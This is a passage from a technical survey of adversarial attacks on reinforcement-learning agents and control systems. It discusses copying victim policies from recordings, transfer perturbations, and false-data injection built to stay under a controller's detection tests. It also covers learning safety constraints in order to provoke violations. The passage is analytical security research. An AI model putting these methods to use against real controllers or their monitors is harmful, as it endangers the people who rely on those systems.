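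The attacker also can't tell from the copy when the perturbation is large enough to change the victim's action. Suppose the victim's score is 0.3 and the copy's is 0.24. The copy's action flips at a perturbation of $0.24/2.4 = 0.1$, but the same perturbation leaves the victim's score at 0.05, so the victim still pushes right.

An observer can tell from a single action only which side of a decision boundary the observation was on, not how far away the boundary is or in which direction it is closest. The observer can partly infer the distance and direction from many actions on both sides, provided the recordings include observations near the boundary that vary in enough directions.

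### Transfer without a recording

Instead of copying the victim, an attacker who has access to the environment can train an ordinary policy in it, use that policy's gradient to compute perturbations, and hope that they transfer to the victim.

Huang and colleagues tested this on four Atari games with three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They then attacked each policy with perturbations computed on another policy, trained with either the same algorithm or a different one. None of these attacks used a recording of the victim.

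The perturbations did the most harm when they came from the victim, less when they came from another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even perturbations from a policy trained with a different algorithm reduced the return significantly in most games, especially at larger values of $\varepsilon$.

Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels, altering each by a lot. In one Pong example, the best such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one. For most combinations of game and algorithm, few-pixel perturbations worked almost as well on policies trained with other algorithms as on the policy used to compute them. This is probably because any competent Pong policy must react to the ball, so the effect of a fake ball depends more on the task than on the quirks of one network.

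The 70% transfer rate described earlier was measured between less independent networks. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) computed perturbations on a DQN that was learning Pong and tested them on another network that had learned from the same experience memory. This is closer to an attack by an observer with an unusually complete record of the victim's experience, and it does not show that perturbations transfer without such a record. The attack they built on this result also used a network trained on the victim's observations, but it interfered with the victim during training.

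### Forcing the worst action

Behzadan and Hsu started their cart-pole experiments from recordings of a finished policy. They used their nine copies in two attacks. There was one copy for each combination of victim (DQN, A2C or PPO2, an implementation of PPO) and recording size.

In the forced-action attack, the copy supplies estimates of the action value $Q$. A separate DQN, the adversary, learns to decide at each step whether to force the victim to take the action that the copy rates lowest. The adversary loses 1 point for each intervention. At the end of the episode, it receives the maximum score of 500 minus the victim's score. If the pole falls after nine steps and the adversary has intervened seven times, its total reward is $491 - 7 = 484$. It therefore learns to end the episode quickly with few interventions.

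In the transfer attack, Behzadan and Hsu used the copy to compute FGSM perturbations with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Whenever a perturbation changed the copy's action, they showed the perturbed observation to the original and counted a success if the original's action changed too. In the table, regret is the return the victim lost in the forced-action attack, and transfers are the successes per 500-step episode in the transfer attack.

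| Victim | Recorded steps | Regret | Interventions | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 490.7 | 7.1 | 175.1 |
| DQN | 2,500 | 488.1 | 8.1 | 78.2 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 486.4 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 490.9 | 8.5 | 156.4 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 487.6 | 8.7 | 151.5 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 487.2 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| PPO2 | 5,000 | 490.2 | 8.7 | 173.9 |
| PPO2 | 2,500 | 487.2 | 7.8 | 113.0 |
| PPO2 | 1,000 | 477.6 | 7.3 | 74.7 |

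The forced-action attack worked almost equally well with every recording. Even in its weakest result, against PPO2 with 1,000 recorded steps, the victim lost about 478 of its 500 points. Full knowledge of the victim would hardly have helped. In a companion paper, *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019), Behzadan and Hsu gave the adversary action values taken from the victims, which then lost between 488 and 491 points, with about seven to nine interventions per episode.

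The main reason is that the copy can contribute very little in this task. There are only two actions, so once the attacker knows which push the victim has chosen, any harmful alternative must be the other one. According to the standard simulator's equations, a cart that starts at rest and is pushed the same way at every step drops its pole after about nine steps. A regret of 491 means that the attacked episodes also lasted about nine steps. An attacker able to force actions could therefore get roughly the same result by repeating one push, without a recording, copy or trained adversary.

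Behzadan and Hsu also assumed that every forced action succeeds. The forced-action attack therefore never has to find a perturbation that makes the victim choose the wrong push, which is the step where an accurate copy would matter most. The attack's results show how quickly wrong actions topple the pole, but they don't show that an observer can cause those actions.

The preparation may not have been passive either. In the training procedure, the victim's policy acts whenever the adversary doesn't intervene at a step. If Behzadan and Hsu followed this procedure as written, the victim took part in the adversary's training. A copy could presumably take the victim's place, but they don't describe doing this.

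### Why the transfer attack needs more recordings

The transfer attack depended much more on the size of the recording. For DQN, the share of steps with a successful transfer fell from 35% with 5,000 recorded steps to 16% with 2,500 and less than 1% with 1,000.

The forced-action attack only needs the copy to rank two pushes correctly when the difference between them is large, but the transfer attack needs the copy's decision boundary to be in nearly the same place as the victim's. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 can flip an action only if the observation is already very close to the boundary. If the copy's boundary is slightly displaced, the perturbations that flip the copy's action occur at steps where the observation is too far from the victim's boundary to flip the victim's action. Cart-pole also has only four inputs, so tiny effects can't add up across many inputs as they do in an image.

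Behzadan and Hsu give a related explanation, that more demonstrations bring the copy's training data closer to the victim's. Their results don't fully test it, because they report only the final number of successes. A low number could mean that the copy's perturbations fail to transfer, or that FGSM rarely finds one that changes the copy's own action. Behzadan and Hsu also made just one copy for each setting, so chance variation in training could explain part of the difference between, for example, 3 transfers for DQN and 75 for PPO2.

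A changed action isn't necessarily harmful. A small perturbation is most likely to change the action when the victim rates two actions almost equally, and a wrong push then does little harm. Behzadan and Hsu don't report the return under the transfer attack. The counts of changed actions are for episodes of 500 steps, the maximum length, so if the victim carried out the changed actions, the pole stayed up despite as many as 175 of them.

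The adversary's perfect view of the rewards matters little in cart-pole, where the reward is always 1. Its replica of the environment matters more, because an adversary with a replica can attack without any recordings, as Huang and colleagues did. The experiment had no control policy trained without the recordings, but the trend in the results partly makes up for this. All copies practised in the same way, and those with more recorded steps produced more transfers, so the recordings probably helped. The trend doesn't show that they were necessary, though, because an independent policy trained to completion might transfer better than any of these half-trained copies.

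### Does copying help beyond using the right algorithm?

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* contains a larger transfer test on Pong. Chen and colleagues attacked victims from the same five algorithm families that their classifier distinguishes. They generated 1,000 FGSM perturbations on each attacking model, with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, and repeated each experiment three times. Attacks succeeded more often when they were generated on a copy from the victim's own family than on an ordinary policy from another family. PPO victims were generally harder to mislead.

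Chen and colleagues conclude that extracting the model makes black-box attacks much more effective. However, the successful models in their comparison were both copies of the victim and members of its algorithm family, while the baseline models were neither. Huang and colleagues had already found that attacks transfer better between policies trained with the same algorithm, even when neither policy is a copy of the other. The shared algorithm family, rather than the copying, could therefore account for the whole advantage in Pong.

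A fair comparison would need a policy from the victim's algorithm family that wasn't trained to imitate the victim. Chen and colleagues had such policies among their shadow models, but they used only policies from other families as the baseline. If sharing a family explains the result, the attacker needs the recording only to identify the victim's algorithm, and could then train an ordinary policy with that algorithm instead of imitating the victim.

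*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides the best evidence that copying itself helps. In TORCS, a driving simulator, its imitation attack reduced the victim's reward more than perturbations from policies trained independently in the same environment did. This was true whether or not the surrogate had the same network architecture as the victim.

But the surrogate in that experiment learned from much more than recorded actions. The attacker queried the victim for its values for all nine actions and trained the surrogate to reproduce the probabilities these values imply. The values show how close each decision was, which actions alone do not. The experiment shows that copying can improve transfer for an attacker with that access. An observer who sees only the chosen action should expect a smaller gain, but none of these experiments measures how much smaller.

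### Black-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks are much stronger than FGSM computed on a substitute policy, but "black-box" still covers very different kinds of access. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on policies that control simulated robots from images. The attack never uses the victim policy's gradients, but it needs access to that policy throughout the attack's training.

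In SEBA, a generator network produces a perturbation for each image, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of the full range. The victim acts on the perturbed image, and the attacker records the action, the reward and the next image. A "shadow" critic learns from this data to estimate the return the victim will collect under attack. The generator then learns to lower that estimate, while a discriminator penalises images that look altered. A learned model of the environment supplies simulated experience, which reduces the amount of real interaction needed, but the victim still has to choose the actions.

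On the running task Cheetah Run, SEBA reduced the victim's average return from 859 to 1.6. A standard white-box attack that computes gradients separately for each image reduced it to 151. Training SEBA on these robot tasks took 160,000 steps in the environment and 800,000 queries to the victim. Once trained, the generator needs no more queries, so the attack may look passive to someone who sees only its last stage.

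One of SEBA's ablation tests suggests why those queries are valuable. The attack was weaker when the critic learned from clean images instead of perturbed ones. On a walking task, the victim's return under attack rose from 36 to 118, compared with 944 without an attack. A passive recording contains only clean observations, so it lacks the victim's responses to perturbed images, which made the critic more accurate. An observer could run SEBA against a copy instead, but would then depend on the attack transferring to the victim, which these tests don't cover.

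BIA learns perturbations from demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants. It also requires the victim to take part in training, as *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* points out.

Other attackers need access to the environment but not to the victim until the attack begins. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer (a network suited to sequences) to choose each perturbation based on earlier observations, actions and perturbations. The transformer also receives an estimate of how much more damage a perturbation will do than is typical in that situation. This lets the attacker aim for a long-term effect, whereas FGSM optimizes only for the current step. In the black-box version, the attacker trains a substitute policy in the clean environment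 and prepares the attack on it.

The results for the Atari game Breakout put a rough limit on what a copy could add. They give the victim's average score when the attacker has full access to it and when the attacker has only a substitute:

| Victim and attack | No attack | Full access | Substitute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, FGSM | 356 | 34 | 118 |
| DQN, temporal attack | 356 | 7 | 28 |
| PPO, FGSM | 427 | 41 | 130 |
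| PPO, temporal attack | 427 | 7 | 20 |

He and colleagues attribute the weaker black-box results partly to gradients that don't match the victim's decisions, and partly to perturbations that fit the substitute too closely. A perfect copy would give the attacker roughly the same results as full access. For FGSM against the DQN victim, that could lower the score by about another 84 points. For the temporal attack, it could lower the score by only about another 21 points, because the substitute already removes 92% of the score. At least in Breakout, a better attack method helps more than a better copy, provided the attacker can train in the game.

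Attacks can also transfer strongly to policies trained from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested black-box transfer attacks on such policies in simulated robot tasks. The attacks reduced success by up to 88%, 99% and 100% on the three tasks they report.

An October 2026 attack on traffic lights is much closer to pure observation. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a junction in Cologne where a PPO controller chooses among eight signal phases every ten seconds. Vehicles report the queue length and waiting time in each lane by radio. The attacker sees the reports from one approach road and the phases the controller chooses, and trains a copy on only two episodes of normal traffic. The copy predicts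 the phase correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a copy trained on reports from all four roads.

The attacker then uses the copy's gradients to decide how many imaginary vehicles to add to the queues on that one road. Saleh and colleagues compared this with several attackers who had the same budget per lane but different knowledge:

| Attacker | Average wait |
|---|---|
| No attack | about 5 s |
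| Random additions to the queue | about 10 s |
| Gradients of the copy | about 15–16 s |
| Always report the longest queue allowed | about 17 s |
| Gradients of the victim, same restrictions | about 17 s |
| Gradients of the victim, no restriction to additions or to one road | about 56 s |

A fixed rule that uses no information about the controller did at least as much damage as disturbances computed from the copy, and as much as those computed from the victim's own gradients under the same restrictions. The linear example suggests that gradients add very little here because FGSM needs a model mainly to decide whether to raise or lower each input, and the attacker can only raise two queue lengths. Gradients became useful only when the attacker could change every input in either direction, which a roadside transmitter on one road can't do.

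The copy let the attacker choose between goals. For example, the attacker could use the copy's gradients to favour phases that serve their own road, shortening the wait there and shifting the delay to the other roads.

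## What an observer can do with only some of the signals

Most of the attackers described so far had matched pairs of observation and action, and many also had a replica of the environment. A real eavesdropper may have less. Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server that runs the policy. The server returns the actions over a separate channel, and the rewards may come from somewhere else. Some of these channels may be private or encrypted, so an attacker may be able to read only one or two.

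Inkawhich and colleagues define four threat models, named after the signals the attacker can read: S (states only), SR (states and rewards), SA (states and actions) and SRA (all three). None of these attackers can use the environment. Without the rewards, an attacker doesn't know what the agent is trying to achieve, and can't tell winning from losing in a game. Without the actions, an attacker doesn't even know how many actions the agent can choose from.

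All four attackers can also alter the frames the victim receives, which in the vehicle example means changing the video on its way to the server.

### A proxy model for each set of signals

The attacker trains a proxy model on whatever task the available signals allow, then uses the proxy to compute perturbations with FGSM or a variant that limits the total change instead of the change to each pixel.

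With states alone, the attacker trains a model to predict the next frame. Inkawhich and colleagues call it the psychic:

$$\text{psychic}(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi}\big[P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big]$$

The next frame depends on the victim's action, which the attacker can't see, so the model learns an average over the actions that the victim's policy $\pi$ would take. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, the model has to predict which way the victim will move the paddle, so it learns part of the policy without any recorded actions. It also learns things that have little to do with the policy, such as how the fish swim in the submarine game Seaquest.

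With states and rewards, the attacker trains a value estimator, the assessor:

$$\text{assessor}(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\Big] = V^\pi(s_t)$$

The attacker waits until an episode ends, then works out the return that followed each recorded state and trains the model to predict it.

With states and actions, the attacker can clone the victim's behaviour directly:

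$$\text{imitator}(s_t) \approx \pi(s_t)$$

FGSM works on the imitator as it does on any copy of the policy. The other two proxies, the value estimator and the frame predictor, output numbers instead of actions. If the attacker used those numbers as the target, the error and its gradient would both be zero, so Inkawhich and colleagues use the output plus a small constant as the target. When the constant is positive, the perturbation lowers the estimated value of the state or darkens the predicted frame. Neither effect has an obvious connection to changing the victim's action.

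Inkawhich and colleagues expected such perturbations to work anyway, because a model trained on a related task should rely on the same parts of the image as the victim. They express the aim as finding a proxy $M$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\nabla_x J_M(x_i) - c\,\nabla_x J_T(x_i)\big\|$$

where $J_M$ and $J_T$ are the losses of the proxy and the victim, $x_i$ is a frame and $c$ is an unknown constant. Only the shape of the two gradients has to match, not their size. The attacker can't compute this quantity without the victim's gradients, so it explains the choice of tasks but isn't something to train on.

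### Choosing when to strike

An attacker who sees all three signals can use any of these proxies, and can also attack less often, which makes the attack harder to detect. For this, the attacker trains a second frame predictor that takes the action as an input. At each step, this model predicts the frame that would follow each possible action, and the value estimator rates each predicted frame. If $q$ is the list of ratings, the attacker computes

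$$c(s_t) = \max\big[\mathrm{softmax}(q)\big] - \min\big[\mathrm{softmax}(q)\big]$$

and perturbs the frame only if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. In Pong, suppose that the ball is far away and the ratings for up, down and stay are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The result is 0.03, so the attacker waits. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the ratings are 1, −1 and −1, the result is 0.68.

The imitator can't be used for this because it predicts which action the victim prefers, not how much worse another action would be. The value estimator has a related weakness because its training data come from a single policy and contain few examples of what follows a bad action.

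### Results in four Atari games

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO policies in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Small random noise alone badly hurt the performance of ordinary agents, probably because Atari frames never contain noise and the agents had overfitted to clean images. They therefore attacked only agents hardened by training on noisy frames, so that any damage would come from transfer and not from noise alone. They perturbed every frame, tried five perturbation sizes and averaged the victim's score over 10 episodes at each size. For comparison, they also used a surrogate trained in the real environment with the same kind of model as the victim.

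The imitator did about as much damage as this surrogate in all four games. The value estimator generally needed larger perturbations to do the same damage, perhaps because returns are noisy and hard to predict exactly. The frame predictor was generally the weakest, but in Breakout it roughly matched the surrogate and the imitator.

Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the exception to Breakout's deterministic dynamics and note that the other games contain elements the agent doesn't control, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. The second point is more convincing, because a hard-coded opponent can be deterministic too. Breakout differs in that the victim's paddle is almost the only object whose movement the game's rules don't determine, so predicting the frame comes close to predicting the policy.

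Inkawhich and colleagues mention encryption as a reason a signal might be hidden, but they don't test it. Encrypting the action channel turns an SA attacker into an S attacker. In Breakout, that would have done little to protect the victim, because the video shows how the paddle moved.

The evidence for similar gradients is mainly visual. The imitator's map of which parts of the image affect its output looked most like the victim's. The value estimator's map emphasised the objects around the submarine in Seaquest more than the submarine itself, and the frame predictor has to account for anything that moves. However, the attacks show that two models can share a weakness even when one outputs an action and the other a whole image.

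The recordings were also very long. Each proxy was trained on buffers of 100,000 recorded steps, with 30 passes through each buffer, for a total of 2.5 million iterations. If each iteration used one batch of 64 examples, the recordings contained about 5.3 million steps, or roughly four days of continuous play at the usual 15 decisions per second.

The surrogate, which used no recordings of the victim, did at least as well as any proxy. In these games, recordings therefore made up for not having access to the environment but were no better than having it. It is also unclear whether the attacker had to record this particular victim, because Inkawhich and colleagues didn't try a frame predictor trained on another player's games. In Pong, such a predictor would learn about the same ball and paddles.

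The timed attack did markedly more damage than perturbing frames at random times, with both using the imitator's gradients. A timed attack based on the surrogate did more damage still, but it also used the surrogate's stronger gradients, so comparing the two timed attacks doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

### Random noise as a rival to the recording

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, studied an observer who sees the victim's states and actions but cannot access the environment and does not know the training algorithm. They recorded 500 episodes and trained a network to predict the victim's next action, or its next ten, from the current state and a short history. For DQN victims, the network predicted the next action correctly 93% of the time in cart-pole, 86% in Space Invaders and 97%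 in Pong. When predicting ten actions, its accuracy was 83%, 82% and 97% respectively.

This accuracy helped the attacker little. In cart-pole, perturbations computed on the copy changed the victim's action more often than Gaussian noise of the same size did. But in all three games they reduced the score only slightly more than noise did, and noise requires no recording. Zhao and colleagues conclude that random noise should be the baseline for every attack of this kind.

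The two studies are compatible because Inkawhich and colleagues had hardened their victim agents against noise. An attacker who only wants to lower an ordinary Atari agent's score may gain almost nothing from recording it. Recording helps when the agent tolerates noise or when the attacker wants a particular effect.

Zhao and colleagues tried one such effect, which they call a time bomb. The attacker perturbs a single frame to change an action several steps later, for example to have time to get away before a hijacked truck crashes. The attack worked better in Space Invaders than in Pong, and better on A2C agents than on agents trained with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. In these tests, the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, about ten times the limit in SEBA if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A later action can also change because the perturbation altered the game's subsequent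 states, so changing that action is much easier than choosing what it will be.

Zhao and colleagues also found that their attacks weakened over an episode. They suspect that the attack pushed the victim into states missing from the recordings, where the copy no longer predicted the victim's behaviour well. This is the compounding-error problem of behaviour cloning, except that the attacker causes the drift.

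### Learning the controlled system instead of the policy

An eavesdropper can also ignore the policy and learn how the system it controls responds to commands. Control engineers call this system the plant, whether it is a motor or a chemical works. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who wants to wreck a plant while sending its controller false sensor readings that look normal. Their simplest plant has a single number as its state:

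$$X_{k+1} = \theta X_k + U_k + W_k$$

$X_k$ is the sensor reading at step $k$, $U_k$ is the controller's command and $W_k$ is a random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$. The gain $\theta$ sets how much of the current state carries over to the next step. The controller knows $\theta$. The attacker doesn't, but can read $X_k$ and $U_k$ and knows the form of the equation and $\sigma^2$.

The attacker only listens for the first $L$ steps, then estimates $\theta$ by least squares. The estimate $\hat\theta$ is the value of $g$ for which $gX_k + U_k$ predicts the next reading with the smallest total squared error over the recording.

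The attacker then takes over both channels, sends harmful commands to the plant and feeds the controller readings from an imaginary plant:

$$V_{k+1} = \hat\theta V_k + U_k + \tilde W_k$$

$\tilde W_k$ is artificial noise with the same variance as the real disturbance. Because $U_k$ is the controller's latest command, the false readings respond to what the controller does, unlike those in a replay attack, which plays back old readings.

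The controller checks for an attack by computing $Y_{k+1} - \theta Y_k - U_k$, where $Y_k$ is the reading it receives. In normal operation, this equals the disturbance, which has variance $\sigma^2$. Under attack, it equals $\tilde W_k + (\hat\theta - \theta)V_k$, and the measured variance approaches $\sigma^2 + (\hat\theta - \theta)^2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average square of the false readings. The controller raises the alarm if the measured variance differs from $\sigma^2$ by more than $\delta$. In a long test, the attacker therefore escapes detection if $|\hat\theta - \theta| < \sqrt{\delta/\rho}$.

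In one simulation, $\theta = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and each command cancels 88% of the current state. With a reasonable estimate, $\rho$ is about 1, so the attacker needs to know $\theta$ only to within about 0.31.

### How long the attacker has to listen

Listening carries no risk of detection in this model, because the attacker changes nothing. It costs only time, and more of it makes the later deception harder to detect. Khojasteh and colleagues prove that, with least squares, the probability of escaping detection in a long test is at least

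$$1 - \frac{2}{(1 + \delta/\rho)^{L/2}}$$

With the numbers above, the bound guarantees a 90% chance of success after 64 steps of listening. The bound is very cautious for short recordings. After 20 steps it guarantees only about 22%, while the usual approximation for the error of a least-squares estimate gives more than 80%. In the simulation, an attacker who had listened for 8 steps succeeded more often than a replay attacker with a 20-step recording.

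They also prove an upper limit that holds for any learning method. If $\theta$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between $-R$ and $R$, the probability of success is at most

$$\frac{I + 1}{\log_2\big(R/\sqrt{\delta/\rho}\big)}$$

where $I$ is the information, in bits, that the recording gives about $\theta$. This limit is loose. In the example they plot, $R$ is 0.9 and the tolerated error is about 0.33, so the limit is 69% even for a recording with no information. An attacker who simply guessed $\theta = 0$ would succeed 37% of the time.

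The variance test has a weakness that favours the attacker: it never detects an error below its tolerance, however long it runs. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analyse a better test, which adds up the evidence from each step until it is strong enough for a decision. For the one-number plant, the expected time before detection is roughly

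$$\frac{2\sigma^2 \log(1/\epsilon)}{(\hat\theta - \theta)^2\,\rho}$$

where a smaller $\epsilon$ means that the controller demands more certainty. Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and keep $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ at 1. An attacker whose estimate is off by 0.1 then stays hidden for about 920 steps, whereas the variance test would never catch this attacker. Halving the error quadruples the time to about 3,700 steps.

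The squared error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/L$, so the time undetected grows in proportion to the time spent listening. In this example, the attacker gains about nine undetected steps for each step of listening. Rangi and colleagues prove that this proportional relationship is the best possible for a wide range of learning methods. The controller can shorten the attack by using stronger commands, but these take more energy.

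Much of what this attacker learns concerns the plant rather than the policy. Someone with an identical motor could measure $\theta$ on it without eavesdropping. The attack also requires far more access than eavesdropping does, because it replaces both the readings and the commands.

### When the controller has no model of the plant either

Khojasteh and colleagues assume that the controller knows the plant perfectly because it has much longer experience with it. An agent trained by a method such as Q-learning has that experience but no equation to check the readings against. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that such an agent can check them against its action values instead.

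The attacker estimates transition probabilities by counting transitions in the recording. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ 50 times and the plant moved to $s'$ 30 of those times, the estimate is 0.6. For state-action pairs that never occur in the recording, the attacker treats every next state as equally likely. The attacker then sends the agent invented states drawn from these probabilities.

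For each pair, the agent computes the average of

$$\hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s')$$

where $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ are its learned values. If the values are accurate and the readings are genuine, the average is close to zero. The agent raises the alarm if the largest average exceeds $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the error in its action values. With enough observations, this test almost certainly detects an attack and avoids false alarms if

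$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar\epsilon$$

$\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest shift, across all pairs, that the attacker's wrong probabilities cause in the expected reward plus discounted value. Rani and Franceschetti call this condition an information advantage because it requires the agent's errors to be small compared with the attacker's. If the attacker has learned even one pair perfectly, $\Phi_{\min}$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, although the agent may still notice the attacker's errors on other pairs.

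The training time that the agent needs for detection grows in proportion to the attacker's listening time $t_b$, at the rate

$$t_b\,\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

up to a constant. Rani and Franceschetti confirmed the proportionality in a simulated random walk over eleven positions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of training and listening times. They used $\gamma = 0.4$, for which the fraction is about 9. With the more common $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 4 million, so the test could be far too demanding for agents that plan a long way ahead.

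Limited coverage hurts this attacker less than one who perturbs a policy's observations. The invented states only have to change plausibly in response to actions the agent normally takes, which are the ones in the recording. An agent that occasionally tried something unusual would have a better chance of exposing the deception.

### Recordings that reveal too little

An observer may miss some of the dynamics of a plant with several interacting parts. Khojasteh and colleagues can extend their guarantee to such plants only if the controller's commands are "persistently exciting", meaning varied enough to set every part of the plant in motion.

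Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* that passive recordings usually fail this condition when a controller holds a plant near a fixed setpoint. Suppose a motor with two internal state variables and one input runs at constant speed. An attacker who cuts the recording into ten-step windows gets the same window repeatedly, but needs 12 independent ones to fully describe what the motor can do. Their attacker therefore injects small test signals, and so is no longer passive.

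Their analysis assumes a plant without noise. In the model of Khojasteh and colleagues, random disturbances keep changing the state, and the attacker learns from how it moves afterwards. A real plant near its setpoint probably lies between the two cases.

Khojasteh and colleagues make a different assumption in the attacker's favour, that the attacker already knows how strongly commands affect the plant. If this strength, $b$, is unknown and the controller always sends $U_k = -0.88X_k$, the attacker cannot tell from any recording whether the plant has $\theta = 1$ and $b = 1$ or $\theta = 1.44$ and $b = 1.5$, because both plants carry over 0.12 of the state to the next step. But an attacker who chooses the wrong pair can still produce convincing readings, as long as the controller keeps to the same rule.

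Ordinary operation can also produce signals varied enough for an observer to learn how a system behaves. Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a motor that a controller switches on and off at random. They trained neural networks on ten 60-second recordings of commands and speeds, using only the two seconds after each switch, when the motor's response is most informative. The networks predicted the motor's current speed from the command and the preceding speeds, with a typical error of about 0.004 radians per second for a motor switching between 0 and 1.

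The attacker may not need to see the commands. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) covers attackers who know the plant's equations and falsify its sensor readings. If a command has the same effect whatever state the plant is in, it moves the true and false states equally, so the attacker can calculate the difference between them without seeing the command. However, an attacker who must estimate the state from sensor readings alone becomes easier to detect as the readings get noisier.

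The pattern of the noise matters as well as its size. Fernandes and colleagues used the gradients of their own models of the motor to compute small errors, added these to their recordings, and trained new networks on the result. These networks made larger mistakes than networks trained on recordings with the same amount of random noise, and the difference grew with the size of the added errors.

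## Learning from safe behaviour what the controller must avoid

Some attackers want to cause a particular kind of harm, such as making a robot crash or a car speed. Lowering the policy's return doesn't guarantee that harm, since a car that stops earns little but endangers hardly anyone. The attacker therefore needs to know what the designers trained the policy to avoid. Recordings of safe behaviour contain clues wherever the policy takes a less rewarding action for no visible reason.

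### Reward under a limit

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy on two signals: the reward, and a cost that counts violations, such as one point for every step above a speed limit. It looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost, and $d$ is the limit. A common method, PPO-Lagrangian, runs PPO on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Training raises $\lambda$ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

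A policy that earns more reward than every policy within the cost limit must exceed that limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call such policies "tempting" and show that an attacker can cause safety violations by perturbing observations to *raise* the reward. On Car-Run, where a simulated car earns reward for speed but has a speed limit, this attack raised the average return from 561 to 625 and the average cost from 0.16 to 184. Perturbations chosen to change the policy's actions as much as possible lowered the reward but often caused few violations, probably because they kept the agent away from dangerous states.

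These reward-raising attacks use the victim's gradients and its critics, the networks that estimate future reward and cost. An observer has access to neither and first has to work out what counts as a cost.

### Inferring the limit from what the expert gives up

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the limit from demonstrations, assuming the reward is known. Anwar, Malik and colleagues illustrate this in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) with an agent that can reach its goal by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but a lion is sitting on it, so the expert always takes the upper one. A learner who knows the reward but not about the lion can still conclude that the lower bridge is forbidden.

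Their method assumes that the expert chooses a trajectory $\tau$ with a probability that grows with its reward $r(\tau)$, as long as $\tau$ avoids the forbidden set $C$:

$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z_C}$$

$Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r}$ over all permitted trajectories, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert prefers higher rewards. Suppose the lower route has a reward of 10, the upper route has a reward of 8, and $\beta = 1$. If both were permitted, the expert would take the upper route about 12% of the time, and the probability of five such choices in a row would be about 0.00002, compared with 1 if the lower route were forbidden.

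However, forbidding anything the expert never did makes $Z_C$ smaller and the recordings more probable, so the best-fitting constraint may forbid a third bridge that is safe but that the expert had no reason to use. Anwar and colleagues counter this with a penalty that favours small forbidden sets.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game. A learner maximises the known reward under the current constraint, and the constraint then changes to separate the learner's behaviour from the expert's as sharply as possible. They found that recordings of several tasks help, because a state that the expert avoids in one task may be harmless in another. But they prove that the recordings identify the true constraint only if there are as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs and the constraint holds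 each of these policies back. A grid with 100 positions and four moves would need 400 policies.

### Three models and one gradient

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues base an attack on constraint inference. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, or 6,000 steps, for each of the four Bullet tasks with simulated cars and drones. The attacker also gets the task reward from a replica environment, but doesn't use the environment's safety cost.

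The first model is a constraint score $\hat c$. It takes an observation and learns to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from a learner that practises in the replica. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2B}\left[\sum_{o' \in \text{recorded}} \big(\hat c(o') + 1\big)^2 + \sum_{o' \in \text{learner}} \big(\hat c(o') - 1\big)^2\right]$$

with $B = 512$ observations from each source. The learner is a PPO-Lagrangian agent that receives the real task reward and treats high values of $\hat c$ as a cost. Learner and score train in alternation for two rounds, with 6,000 steps of practice in each.

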